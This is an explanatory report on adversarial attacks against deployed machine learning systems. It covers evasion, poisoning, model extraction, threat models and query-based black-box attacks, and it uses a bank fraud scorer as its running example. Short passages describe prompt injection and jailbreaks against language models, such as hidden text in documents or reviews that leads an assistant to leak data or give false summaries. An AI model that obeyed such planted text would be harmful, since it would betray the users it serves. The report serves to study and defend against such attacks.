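# Threat models and the risk of adversarial attacks on deployed machine learning systems

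## Trained models, deployed systems and the kinds of attack on them

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine learning system err, or reveal information it holds, by someone who gains from the result. Examples include a spammer rewording a message to get past a mail filter and a thief making a fraudulent card payment look ordinary. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Its central finding is that a model can be right on nearly every ordinary input and still fail on inputs designed to fool it. The harm from an attack depends partly on the model, but also on who can reach the inputs, what they stand to gain and the consequences of an error.

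### From past payments to a score

A bank can train a model to detect fraudulent payments using its records of past payments. Each record describes a payment with numbers called features, such as the amount, the hour, the age of the account and the distance from the customer's last purchase. Each record also has a label, fraud or genuine, which the bank learned afterwards. The model is a formula that turns the features into a score, using adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program computes scores for the past payments, measures the loss, which is how far the scores are from the labels, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats these steps many times.

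After training comes inference, when the parameters stay fixed and the bank runs the model on new payments whose labels nobody knows yet. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing the rules in fraud systems, describes a common arrangement in which the model trains offline on historical data and then gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, typically the probability of fraud given the features.

The bank turns the score into a decision by setting a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a payment that scores 0.49 goes through and one that scores 0.51 does not. A lower threshold catches more fraud but holds up more honest customers. An attacker needs a score below the threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, point out that the operator can undo a narrow success by lowering the threshold slightly, so an attacker does better to push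 the score as far below it as the circumstances allow.

### The system around the model

The model is one stage in processing a payment. An app or a card terminal captures the payment, software converts the raw record into features (preprocessing), and the model computes a score from them. Rules then turn the score into an action, people review the doubtful cases, and the bank releases the payment, blocks it or calls the customer.

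The rules can use the features as well as the score. *ARMS* describes a system in which one rule may accept any payment that scores below 0.5, while another declines payments above a risky amount or raises an alert. A single payment can trigger rules that contradict each other, so each rule has a priority. Staff can also switch any rule on or off at any time. A thief who has lowered a payment's score to 0.1 may therefore still have it declined by a rule about its amount.

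Alerts go to human specialists, who use internal and external data and may ask the account owner about the transaction, according to *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020). *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) reports that investigators in an online shop's anti-fraud department cancel orders, block users and write new rules against similar fraud, and that their findings often become the labels on which the department trains its model. An attack that evades the current model can therefore become training data for the next one if someone notices it.

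Human review has limited capacity, which is a weakness of the system however good the model's score is. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, policies based on a score threshold achieve less when analyst capacity is halved, because fewer alerts reach a human. An attacker who could trigger a large number of false alerts would presumably create the same shortage without disguising his own payment.

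Much of the research leaves out the rest of the deployed system. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) criticises the field for attacking stand-alone models, when a real attacker has to get an input through every filter that comes before the model. Those filters make real attacks harder than laboratory ones. The paper also notes that real attacks are easier in one respect, because researchers usually require the change to the input to be invisible to a person and a real attacker doesn't have to meet that requirement. Practitioners tend to think about the whole system. In the interviews behind *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), they often described one or more pipelines with several uses of machine learning in them, and some moved from evasion to cryptographic keys within a single sentence.

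### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a trained model give a wrong output. Research on images uses a narrower definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) requires the altered input to look natural and to differ only slightly from a real one, so two pictures can look identical to a person while the network names the animal correctly in only one. The broader definition suits fraud better, since nobody inspects a payment the way they would a photograph.

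Slight changes to many features can add up to a large change in a model's score. For example, a bank might compute a fraud score as a weighted sum of 100 features, each scaled from 0 to 1, with half of the weights equal to 0.1 and half equal to −0.1. The bank blocks any payment that scores above 0.5, and a payment with a stolen card scores 0.7. If the thief lowers every feature that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every feature that has a negative weight by 0.05, each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Together, the changes reduce it by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. The score falls to 0.2 and the payment goes through, although each feature has moved by only a twentieth of its range.

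If the thief instead moved each feature up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by only about 0.05, a tenth as much. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. If each of n features moves by ε in the harmful direction and the weights have an average size of m, the score shifts by ε × m × n. The typical random shift grows only with the square root of n. With weights of equal size, the harmful shift is therefore 10 times the random one for 100 features, and nearly 350 times for a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels, which contains 120,000 numbers. This is why a model can withstand heavy random noise but fail on a small change chosen by an attacker.

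The thief in this example had two advantages that real thieves often lack. He could change all 100 features, and he could change each one freely. If he controlled only ten, moving each by 0.05 would lower the score by 0.05, and the bank would still stop the payment. He would have to move each of the ten by more than 0.2. In many applications, changing one feature can also change others or defeat the attacker's purpose. Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on a detector of malicious PDF files, where an attacker cannot simply remove content and where adding content may alter several features at once.

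He also knew which direction was harmful for each feature, which is what a gradient provides. The gradient of a score is a list with one number per feature, giving how fast the score rises as that feature rises. Biggio and colleagues show that for a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights. For a neural network, which has many layers, a computer finds the gradient by the same procedure used in training. Training computes how the loss changes with the parameters and adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker can use the procedure to compute how the loss changes with the input, then adjust the input to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once, keeps only the plus or minus sign for each feature, and moves every feature by ε in that direction.

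A simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. An attack that changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A more complex neural network, trained on all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the images changed in this way.

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave in strongly non-linear ways even within a small change to an image, and more so in the attack's direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear scores but only a rough guide to deep networks. The attack does not depend on the explanation being right, because a gradient can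 point in the right direction even when the score does not change linearly.

An attacker who only follows the gradient can also fail, because the altered input may end up unlike anything in the training data. The model's score for such inputs is arbitrary, so an attacker working from an estimate of the model cannot be confident of success. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack's objective that moves the altered input closer to known legitimate examples. The attacker has to make more changes but is more likely to succeed. In a fraud system, this would mean imitating real customers.

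In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a message past a linear spam filter and leave it readable. Spammers were doing the calculation above by guesswork when they misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of ordinary mail. The field drew wide attention only after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in networks that recognise images. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes averaging 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, about half of the answers were still correct under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but none were correct under adversarial changes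 roughly a sixteenth as strong. Biggio and colleagues independently developed gradient-based attacks in the same year. Biggio and Roli complain that much later work dates the field from these image results and rediscovers what the spam researchers already knew.

### The families of attack

Changing the input is one of several ways to attack a model. The standard reference for the others is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's objective, and what the attacker can control and knows. The objectives come from ordinary computer security. Attacks on integrity make the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, attacks on availability keep other people from using the system properly, and attacks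 on confidentiality extract information the owner meant to keep secret. NIST classifies these last attacks under "privacy", the usual term in the field.

| Family | What the attacker touches | Stage | What the victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs to a trained model | Deployment | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Data for training or retraining | Training | Integrity or availability |
| Model extraction | Queries, and the answers to them | Deployment | Confidentiality of the model |
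| Privacy attacks on training data | Queries and answers, sometimes the parameters | Deployment | Confidentiality of the records |

Evasion does not change the model. The bank's model gives the next customer's payment the same score it would have given if the thief had not adjusted the 100 features.

Poisoning changes a model through its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) explains that SpamBayes, a spam filter that learned from users' mail, scored each word by how often it occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, combined these into a score for the message, and used two thresholds to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure. An attacker can poison the filter by sending messages stuffed with dictionary words. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, ordinary words carry higher spam scores, and legitimate mail begins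 to land in the spam folder. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this kind of availability attack to make the filter useless while controlling only 1% of the training messages. They also built a narrower version that kept a victim from receiving particular messages. Poisoning can serve integrity attacks too. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to any input they want the model to misjudge.

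Model extraction means copying what a model can do by collecting its outputs for many queries. The copy can be useful without having the same parameters. As Vassilev and colleagues note, extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker with a working copy of a fraud-scoring model can study it for as long as they like.

Privacy attacks on training data try to learn about the people in the records. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training set. Training lowers the model's loss on the records it uses, so an unusually low loss on one record suggests that the model was trained on it. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was in it reveals their diagnosis. Other attacks reconstruct individual records or estimate facts about the whole set, such as the share of people with a sensitive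 attribute.

The 2025 taxonomy has a separate part for generative models, which produce text or images. Many of the older attacks also work on them, and large language models have an additional weakness because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will read it, meant to change what the model does. The attacker may type the text directly or, in what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, hide it in a web page or document that the model will process for somebody else. Depending on the wording and what the model can access, the result can be a false summary, a leak of the user's data or a service that stops working.

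NIST also adds an objective that the older scheme lacked, misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants the model to do something it can do but its owner has tried to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions. A prompt that defeats such restrictions is a jailbreak. The victim of the misuse may be a third party who never used the system. Prompt injection and jailbreaks resemble evasion because they work through the input to a trained model, but the attacker wants a forbidden or hijacked action rather than the wrong label sought in classic evasion.

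The discussion below focuses on evasion of trained models, because evasion requires the least from the attacker. Anyone who can make a payment or stand in front of a camera can submit an input. Poisoning requires some control over the training process, and Vassilev and colleagues judge it difficult to carry out in the real world for that reason. It becomes a practical concern when an operator retrains a model on data that its users supply, as fraud departments do. Extraction becomes a practical concern when a copied model helps an attacker prepare an evasion.

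## What a threat model states, and who the attackers are

Evasion requires little of an attacker, but how little depends on the system and the attacker. A threat model states an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Without one, the claim that a model resists attack has no definite meaning, because a model that withstands a thief with a stolen card may fail against a former employee who kept a copy of the model. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, point out that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker. Whether such an attacker exists depends on the application. A full risk analysis also has to consider the effort an attack takes, the harm it does and how easily the operator could recover.

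### Goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy

The goal is the result the attacker wants. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong output, as when someone tries to pass a face check as a named account holder. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, as when a banned visitor tries to walk past a camera without being recognised. The attacker's freedom to choose the input also matters. For example, a thief who can try any of a thousand stolen cards has an easier task than one who must empty a particular account.

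An attacker's goal can be broader than causing a wrong label. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which real cars with automated driving stopped for a "phantom", a human figure with no depth. The developers had tuned the cars to give priority to human silhouettes, so stopping was correct under that policy, but the attack still worked because nobody was in the road.

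Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the system, and it has four main parts:

- the training data, meaning the records from which the model learned
- the features, meaning which numbers the system computes from an input and how
- the algorithm, such as a decision tree or a neural network, with its settings
- the parameters that training produced

An attacker who has the first three can train a close substitute for the model without seeing its parameters. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) divides attackers' knowledge more finely. For example, an attacker may know that a company trained its model on a public dataset, but not how the company transformed the data first. The least informed attacker knows only the model's task, such as detecting fraud in a bank's payments.

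Researchers usually call an attacker who knows everything "white-box", one who knows nothing "black-box", and anyone in between "grey-box". Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, two papers describe white-box attackers, but only one of those attackers has the training data. A third paper uses "grey-box" for an attacker with almost the same knowledge as the one without the data. They recommend describing knowledge as "perfect", "limited" or "zero" and naming the component it applies to. For example, an attacker with perfect knowledge of the model and zero knowledge of the preprocessing has limited knowledge of the system.

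The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are safer when they describe only access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the parameters and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see scores or decisions. In either case, the threat model still has to cover the preprocessing, the rules and the human reviewers.

Knowledge of the system is also different from expertise in the field. A card thief may know a lot about card payments but nothing about a particular bank's scoring model. Apruzzese and colleagues think every threat model should assume an expert attacker, because nobody can measure expertise reliably and a lucky first guess can substitute for it.

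Capabilities are what the attacker can alter and observe. For models that classify or predict, Vassilev and colleagues list control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment and the source code, as well as the ability to submit queries. They add one restriction, called a label limit, under which the attacker can insert training records but cannot choose their labels. A bank's customers are roughly in this position, because their payments become training records and the bank decides which were fraud.

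A threat model needs to be equally precise about what the attacker observes. Bitton and colleagues distinguish between attackers who receive the model's score for each possible answer, those who receive only the decision, and those who can only manipulate what a sensor records, for instance by placing an object in front of a camera. An attacker who sees the scores can tell whether his last change helped, even when the decision stayed the same.

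Strategy is how the attacker uses his knowledge and capabilities to reach the goal. If he has the model's parameters, he can use the gradient to find adversarial examples. Otherwise, he can query the system repeatedly, or he can build a substitute model, make an adversarial example on it, and try that example on the real system, which is called a transfer attack. An attacker can also tamper with the code around the model.

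The order of moves also affects strategy. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit first. If the attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect the resulting inputs and train on them. A defender who must commit to a model first has to prepare for every method the attacker might choose afterwards. Spam filtering is a repeated contest in which each side adjusts to the other, and payment fraud is similar.

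### Cost

A threat model with these four parts can still describe an attack that nobody would bother to make. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want it to include the costs to both attacker and defender. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 27% did not mention cost. More than half tried to measure it, but they often counted queries or computing time and left out the attacker's own hours and skill.

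Their procedure has three steps. The designer first compares what the attacker would gain with the resources the attack would require, to estimate roughly how likely it is. The designer then combines that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, and finally weighs the risk against the cost of a countermeasure and its upkeep, along with any loss of performance. An easy attack that gains the attacker little can deserve more attention than a devastating one that would take a team of specialists a year.

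The attacker's gain often differs from the defender's loss, and the loss can fall on someone other than the party that built the system. Suppose ransomware gets past a malware detector and the company that bought the detector pays the ransom. The attacker gains that sum and the buyer loses it, but the firm that built the detector may lose almost nothing if its contract excludes liability. That firm is best able to fix the weakness, but it then has little financial reason to do so. Losses from card fraud may likewise fall on the bank, the shop or the cardholder, so a threat model should state whose loss it counts.

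### Open, closed and invisible systems

An attacker's knowledge depends heavily on how the operator releases the system. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public, as with the driving software OpenPilot or the language model GPT-2. People can use a closed system but not inspect it. Some closed systems, such as Google Translate, are free to query, while others charge a fee or limit the number of queries.

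In both kinds, the user normally controls the input and sees the output. An invisible system doesn't show its output to the people it evaluates. They may not know whether, when or why it acted on their input, or what changed as a result. Any feedback may arrive late or come from another system. For example, an employee whose computer loses its connection on Thursday cannot tell whether the firm's intrusion detector raised an alarm on Monday, a technician made a decision or a cable failed.

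A detector that is open to its developers may be invisible to the administrators who run it. A system can also be partly invisible. A thief who pays with a stolen card learns within seconds whether the payment went through, but he does not learn the fraud system's score, whether a refusal came from the model or a rule, or whether an approved payment has put the account on a list for review.

Hiding a system makes an attacker's experiments harder to interpret, but it does not correct the model's errors, so an attack found by luck still works. The protection also disappears if an insider explains the system to an outsider.

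### Changing objects and changing numbers

Many published attacks directly change the features, which are the numbers a model receives. Researchers call the set of possible feature values the feature space, and the set of real inputs, such as payments, programs or faces, the problem space. Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually has to work in the problem space, and the operator's software computes the features.

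It can be hard to find real actions that produce the feature values an attacker wants. To lower the feature "distance from the customer's last purchase", a thief has to buy from a different shop, and that may also change the type of goods and the usual price. He can lower "payments in the last 24 hours" only by waiting. Vassilev and colleagues report the same difficulty in network security, where attack methods developed for images produced feature values that no real network traffic could have.

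A physical object used in an attack, such as a printed pattern, must also work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and despite the camera's own distortions. An attacker can avoid most of these difficulties with camera-feed injection, which means replacing the camera's signal with prepared video before it reaches the identity check. A threat model for a face check should therefore specify whether the attacker can only stand in front of the camera or can also replace its signal.

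Attackers can target the preprocessing that converts an object into numbers for the model. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the software that shrinks pictures to the size a model expects. The attacker prepares a large picture that shows one thing at full size and another after shrinking. The model labels the shrunken picture correctly, so testing the model alone would not reveal a problem, but the label is wrong for the picture the user submitted.

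### How much the attacker may change

An attacker's capabilities are usually limited. For example, a spammer can rewrite a message completely, but the message still has to advertise something. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases, ordered roughly from the strictest limit to no limit.

| Limit | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that no person can tell it from the original | No convincing case found |
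| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that security guards do not notice |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| No limit | Anything | A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

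In the first two rows the attacker has to start from a particular input that he did not choose, but in the other three he can build one from scratch. The attacks also differ in who sees the input. Viewers of a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with cropped edges or an odd border, while a guard at a door is against him. When a thief holds a stolen phone up to a mask to unlock it, there may be no one watching.

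Most research on defences assumed something close to the first row. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by no more than a set amount, ε. Researchers measure the change with a norm, a formula that turns a list of changes into one number. Serban and colleagues describe the three usual norms. The L0 norm counts how many features changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, so it is 0.05 in the earlier example, where a thief moved 100 features by 0.05 each.

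A bound on the L∞ or L2 norm of a change to a picture is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L∞ norm of that change is 1, the largest possible, though hardly anyone would see a difference. Pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can also range from nearly identical to obviously damaged.

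The mismatch is worse for payments, because a bound can exclude changes that are easy for the attacker and allow ones that are impossible. Suppose the amount ranges from 0 to 1,000 euros, the age of the account ranges from 0 to 20 years, and the system scales both to between 0 and 1. An L∞ bound of 0.05 excludes reducing a payment from 900 euros to 90, which the thief can easily do, but allows making the account a year older, which he can't do.

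Real attackers also have options that no bound covers. Researchers have made stickers that cause a network to misread a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign could put a bag over it or knock it down. Either method works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines has some reason to alter his number plate subtly, since the police could inspect it. But a misread plate can lead to human review of the photograph, so a spray or cover that hides the plate from people as well would serve him better. An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong.

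A defence built for one limit may give no protection under another. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits, a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit plainly readable, the network got every image wrong. A straight line drawn across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

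Norm bounds are still useful in research because a small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so a program can test millions of altered images without asking a person to label each one. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds that such work can reveal how networks fail in ways that later matter for security. Limits on the number of changed features can also be realistic, and Gilmer and colleagues accept one in earlier research on spam. Their 2018 survey, which is mostly about images, found no convincing case for invisible changes, but that may not hold for every later application. The limit in a threat model should come from what the attacker needs to preserve, and a norm is appropriate only if it matches that requirement.

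### The possible attackers

Bitton and colleagues define an attacker as an individual, group or state that harms, or could harm, a system's security or safety. A more specific description is helpful for a deployed model, because an attacker's motive and access tend to go together.

| Attacker | Likely motive | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Money, or entry to somebody's account | A customer's access, through stolen cards or false accounts |
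| Ordinary customer | A loan, a better price, keeping an account | Their own account and application forms |
| Insider | Money or a grudge | Rules, features and labels, sometimes the parameters |
| Competitor | A copy of the model, or damage to a rival | A paid account and many queries |
| State | Intelligence, sabotage or control | Anything from public access to stolen parameters |
| Researcher | A publication, a reward, a safer system | The public interface, or permission to test |
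| Author of content that a model will read | Changing what the model does for someone else | A web page, a document or an email |

The access listed for an insider or a competitor follows from their position and doesn't show how often they attack. An insider is dangerous mainly because one conversation can give an outside criminal the knowledge he lacks. A state can pay for more time and specialists than a gang can, but Apruzzese and colleagues note that even states have limited resources, so analysts who assume otherwise should state that assumption.

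Motive also determines how many times the attacker needs to succeed. A spammer earns very little from one message, so he has to send many, usually with automated tools, and that volume distinguishes him from ordinary users. Someone who wants to enter one rich person's bank account needs to succeed only once and can take weeks to prepare.

Researchers use the same methods as criminals and differ mainly in having permission and in what they do with the results. For example, a bank may hire testers to carry out real attacks under controlled conditions, trying to get fraudulent payments past its fraud-scoring model.

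An attacker without an account on the system can still attack a language model by changing something it will read while it works. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability resource control. For example, if a customer asks an assistant to summarise a product's reviews, anyone who can post a review can attempt a prompt injection. Checking the identity of the assistant's users does not stop this attacker, because the logged-in user is often the victim.

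### Cases at the edge of the definition

An adversarial attack meets three conditions: someone acts deliberately, the system errs or reveals information it holds, and that person gains. Vassilev and colleagues similarly describe attacks as "deliberate interference" and exclude design flaws that make a system inaccurate when nobody is attacking it.

A customer who pays off his credit card to raise his credit score acts deliberately and gains from it. This is not an attack, because the system makes no error. The score estimates whether he will repay his debts, and he now owes less, so a higher score is reasonable. Suppose he instead borrows from a friend to pay off the card for the one day on which the card company reports his balance, then charges the card again to pay the friend back. His score rises although his total debt is the same, so the system has made an error that he planned. That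 meets the definition of an attack even if it breaks no law. Deliberate action for gain is an attack only if the output no longer matches what the system is supposed to estimate. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

A thief who splits 1,200 euros into three payments because the bank reviews any payment above 1,000 has attacked the system, since he deliberately gets a fraud through it for his own gain. If the limit is a fixed rule, he has not used an adversarial example, because no trained model gave a wrong output. But if he splits the sum because the bank's trained model rates small payments as safe, and the model passes all three, each payment is an adversarial example. The bank can respond to the first attack by adding a rule about daily totals, but it may need new features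 and a retrained model to stop the second.

Intent distinguishes an attack from an accident. A man who wears a mask of another person's face at a selfie check to open an account in that person's name is making a presentation attack, which means showing a false face or voice to a real camera or microphone. If he has a cold and has forgotten to take off a surgical mask, any resulting error is an accident, even though the camera might record the same amount of covered skin. The operator often cannot tell what the user intends, so it has to design the check for both cases.

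If a faulty sensor sends wrong readings and the model makes a wrong prediction, that is a failure of reliability, however much damage it does, because nobody intended it. It is an attack if someone broke the sensor to cause the error. An attacker can also exploit a fault he didn't cause, as when a thief discovers that a broken card terminal omits the location of each purchase and uses stolen cards there to make the fraud scorer fail.

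### A threat model for a fraud scorer

Suppose a bank scores online card payments with the weighted sum of 100 features described earlier. The attacker is a criminal who buys stolen card details, orders goods with them, and resells the goods. He has no help from inside the bank. The bank would need separate threat models for an employee who leaks the rules and for a customer who falsely disputes his own purchases.

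The fraudster wants a payment approved and the goods delivered before anyone stops the order. He can use any stolen card for this. He has no knowledge of the parameters, the training data or the rules, and only limited knowledge of the features, since he can guess that the bank looks at the amount, the hour, the shop, the delivery address and the device. He is an expert in card fraud.

The fraudster can control about ten of the model's 100 features, and only by changing the real purchase. He cannot change the cardholder's history or the age of the account. He sees whether the bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks the cardholder to confirm it, but he never sees the model's score. Two or three refusals make a card useless, so each experiment costs him money. His changes are content-constrained, meaning the purchase can take any form as long as he can resell the goods and collect them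 from the delivery address.

He imitates an ordinary customer, notes which purchases succeed and repeats them until they stop working. He controls only ten features, so he needs the large changes calculated earlier to get below the threshold, and the rules and the human reviewers may still stop the order.

Whether the thief is likely to try a more sophisticated attack depends on what it would cost and earn him. Suppose a stolen card costs him 20 euros, a successful order earns 200, and 15% of his cards succeed. He makes 0.15 × 200 − 20 = 10 euros per card. If 5,000 euros' worth of work on a substitute model raised his success rate to 40%, he would make 0.40 × 200 − 20 = 60 euros per card. The extra 50 euros per card would cover the cost of the work after 100 cards. If the bank usually changes its model or rules before he can use 100 cards, the work does not pay and he will keep guessing.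 If he can sell the method to other thieves, or if many banks use the same scorer, it may pay within days.

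## What each level of access allows an attacker to do

The card thief in the last example saw only approvals and refusals, not scores, so he had to guess which input would work. An attacker with more access can calculate one. The model's parameters help him most, followed by its scores, then its decisions alone. An attacker with none of these can prepare his input on a substitute model or submit it untested. The less access he has, the more queries he needs or the lower his chance of success.

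### The attacker has the parameters

An attacker with the parameters can run the model on his own computer and compute gradients there. The fast gradient sign method, described earlier, does this once:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, θ is the set of parameters, J is the loss, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

One step often fails to fool a neural network, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Stronger attacks take many small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current input and moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. If any feature is then more than ε from its original value, he moves it back to that limit. He repeats this until his copy of the model gives the wrong answer.

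The attacker can do all of this without querying the operator's system. It takes only computing time, and he knows before he submits an input that the model will get it wrong. He nearly always succeeds against a model with no special defence, although the rules and reviewers around the model may still stop him.

### The attacker sees scores

An attacker who can't see the parameters can still estimate the gradient from the model's scores. Suppose the bank's fraud model returned its score for every payment. The attacker could submit a payment, then submit it again with one feature raised by 0.01. If the score rose by 0.001, the slope for that feature would be 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. Repeating this for all 100 features would take 101 queries, including the one for the unchanged payment. Because the score is a weighted sum of the features, its gradient is the list of weights, so those queries would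 reveal every weight.

A neural network's gradient varies with the input, so the attacker has to estimate it again at every step. For a colour picture of 120,000 numbers, changing one number at a time takes 120,001 queries per step. The attacker can avoid most of these queries by changing all the numbers at once in a random pattern and recording the score. Averaging several such patterns, with more weight on those that lowered the score most, gives a rough gradient. The attacker can also work without a gradient, by changing a random patch of the picture and keeping the change if the score falls.

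In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) doubt that any security-critical system would return such scores. They tested a commercial detector of sexual images that returned only a rating from 1 to 5. Coarse ratings hinder the attacker, since rounding a score to one decimal place would hide the rise of 0.001 in the bank example. The most extreme rounding leaves only a yes-or-no decision.

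### The attacker sees only decisions

An attacker who sees only decisions can still find the decision boundary, the line between inputs that the model labels one way and inputs that it labels another. Suppose he wants a photograph of a dog to get any other label, with as little change as possible. Most attacks of this kind go through the same steps:

1. He finds a version of the photograph that the model gets wrong, however heavily altered.
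2. He tests the picture halfway between the original and the altered version, then halves the remaining interval again and again. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance.
3. He tries a slightly different direction. If a picture at the same distance from the original in that direction also gets a wrong label, he searches there for a closer point on the boundary.
4. He repeats the last two steps until the change is small enough.

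The first attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later work has cut that by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Debenedetti and colleagues compared several attacks on a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries to bring the median change down to 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel, and RayS needed 328. HopSkipJump estimates a gradient by testing many random directions near the boundary. RayS considers only changes that move every pixel up or down by the same amount, and it searches by flipping the direction of whole blocks of pixels.

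Getting one chosen label is much harder than getting any wrong label, because most directions in which an image can be changed never reach the chosen class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an example picture of the class the attacker wants. It brightens the original image's pixels where the example is brighter and darkens them where the example is darker, all by the same amount. On ImageNet, directions from a picture of the wanted class reached that class 10.1% of the time, against 0.5% for directions from an unrelated picture. The attack tests each direction with a single query. If the test fails, it rotates, crops or recolours the example, or adds noise to it, and tries again. Once a direction works, the attack shrinks the change with the method from RayS.

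The attack was run on 1,000 pictures from each dataset, including CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The table gives the share of attacks that had succeeded after each number of queries.

| Attack by Yuan and colleagues | Limit per pixel | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 0.03 | 46.7% | 67.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet, chosen label, 1 example | 0.2 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
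| ImageNet, chosen label, 30 examples | 0.2 | 36.2% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label, 1 example | 0.03 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, after adversarial training | 0.03 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

On ImageNet, it was harder for the attacker to make the model output a chosen label, even though the attacker could change each pixel by nearly seven times as much. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 81.0% to 5.7%.

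Models that use tabular data, such as loan applications, are no safer from attack than models that use images. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) compares black-box and white-box attacks and reports success rates often above 95% against models trained on a credit card approval dataset. A real applicant would benefit from such an attack only if they could make the required changes to their own application.

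Average query counts from different papers are often not comparable. Yuan and colleagues average over successful attacks only, while *STROKE* (2026), an attack that covers 1% or 2% of a picture, counts each failure as if it had used the whole query limit. Leaving out failures can hide a large difference in efficiency. In the CIFAR-10 test with a chosen label, RayS succeeded only 38.9% of the time, yet it averaged 1,664 queries per success, close to GuidedRay's 1,628. If every failure counts as 5,000 queries, the averages become about 3,700 for RayS and 2,270 for GuidedRay.

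An attack can also use fewer queries by making larger changes. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes an attack that succeeded against a film-review classifier 98% to 99% of the time, using an average of 475 to 747 queries depending on its settings. It needed at most a quarter as many queries as two older attacks, but it changed two to four times as much of the text.

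### Why a refused query costs more

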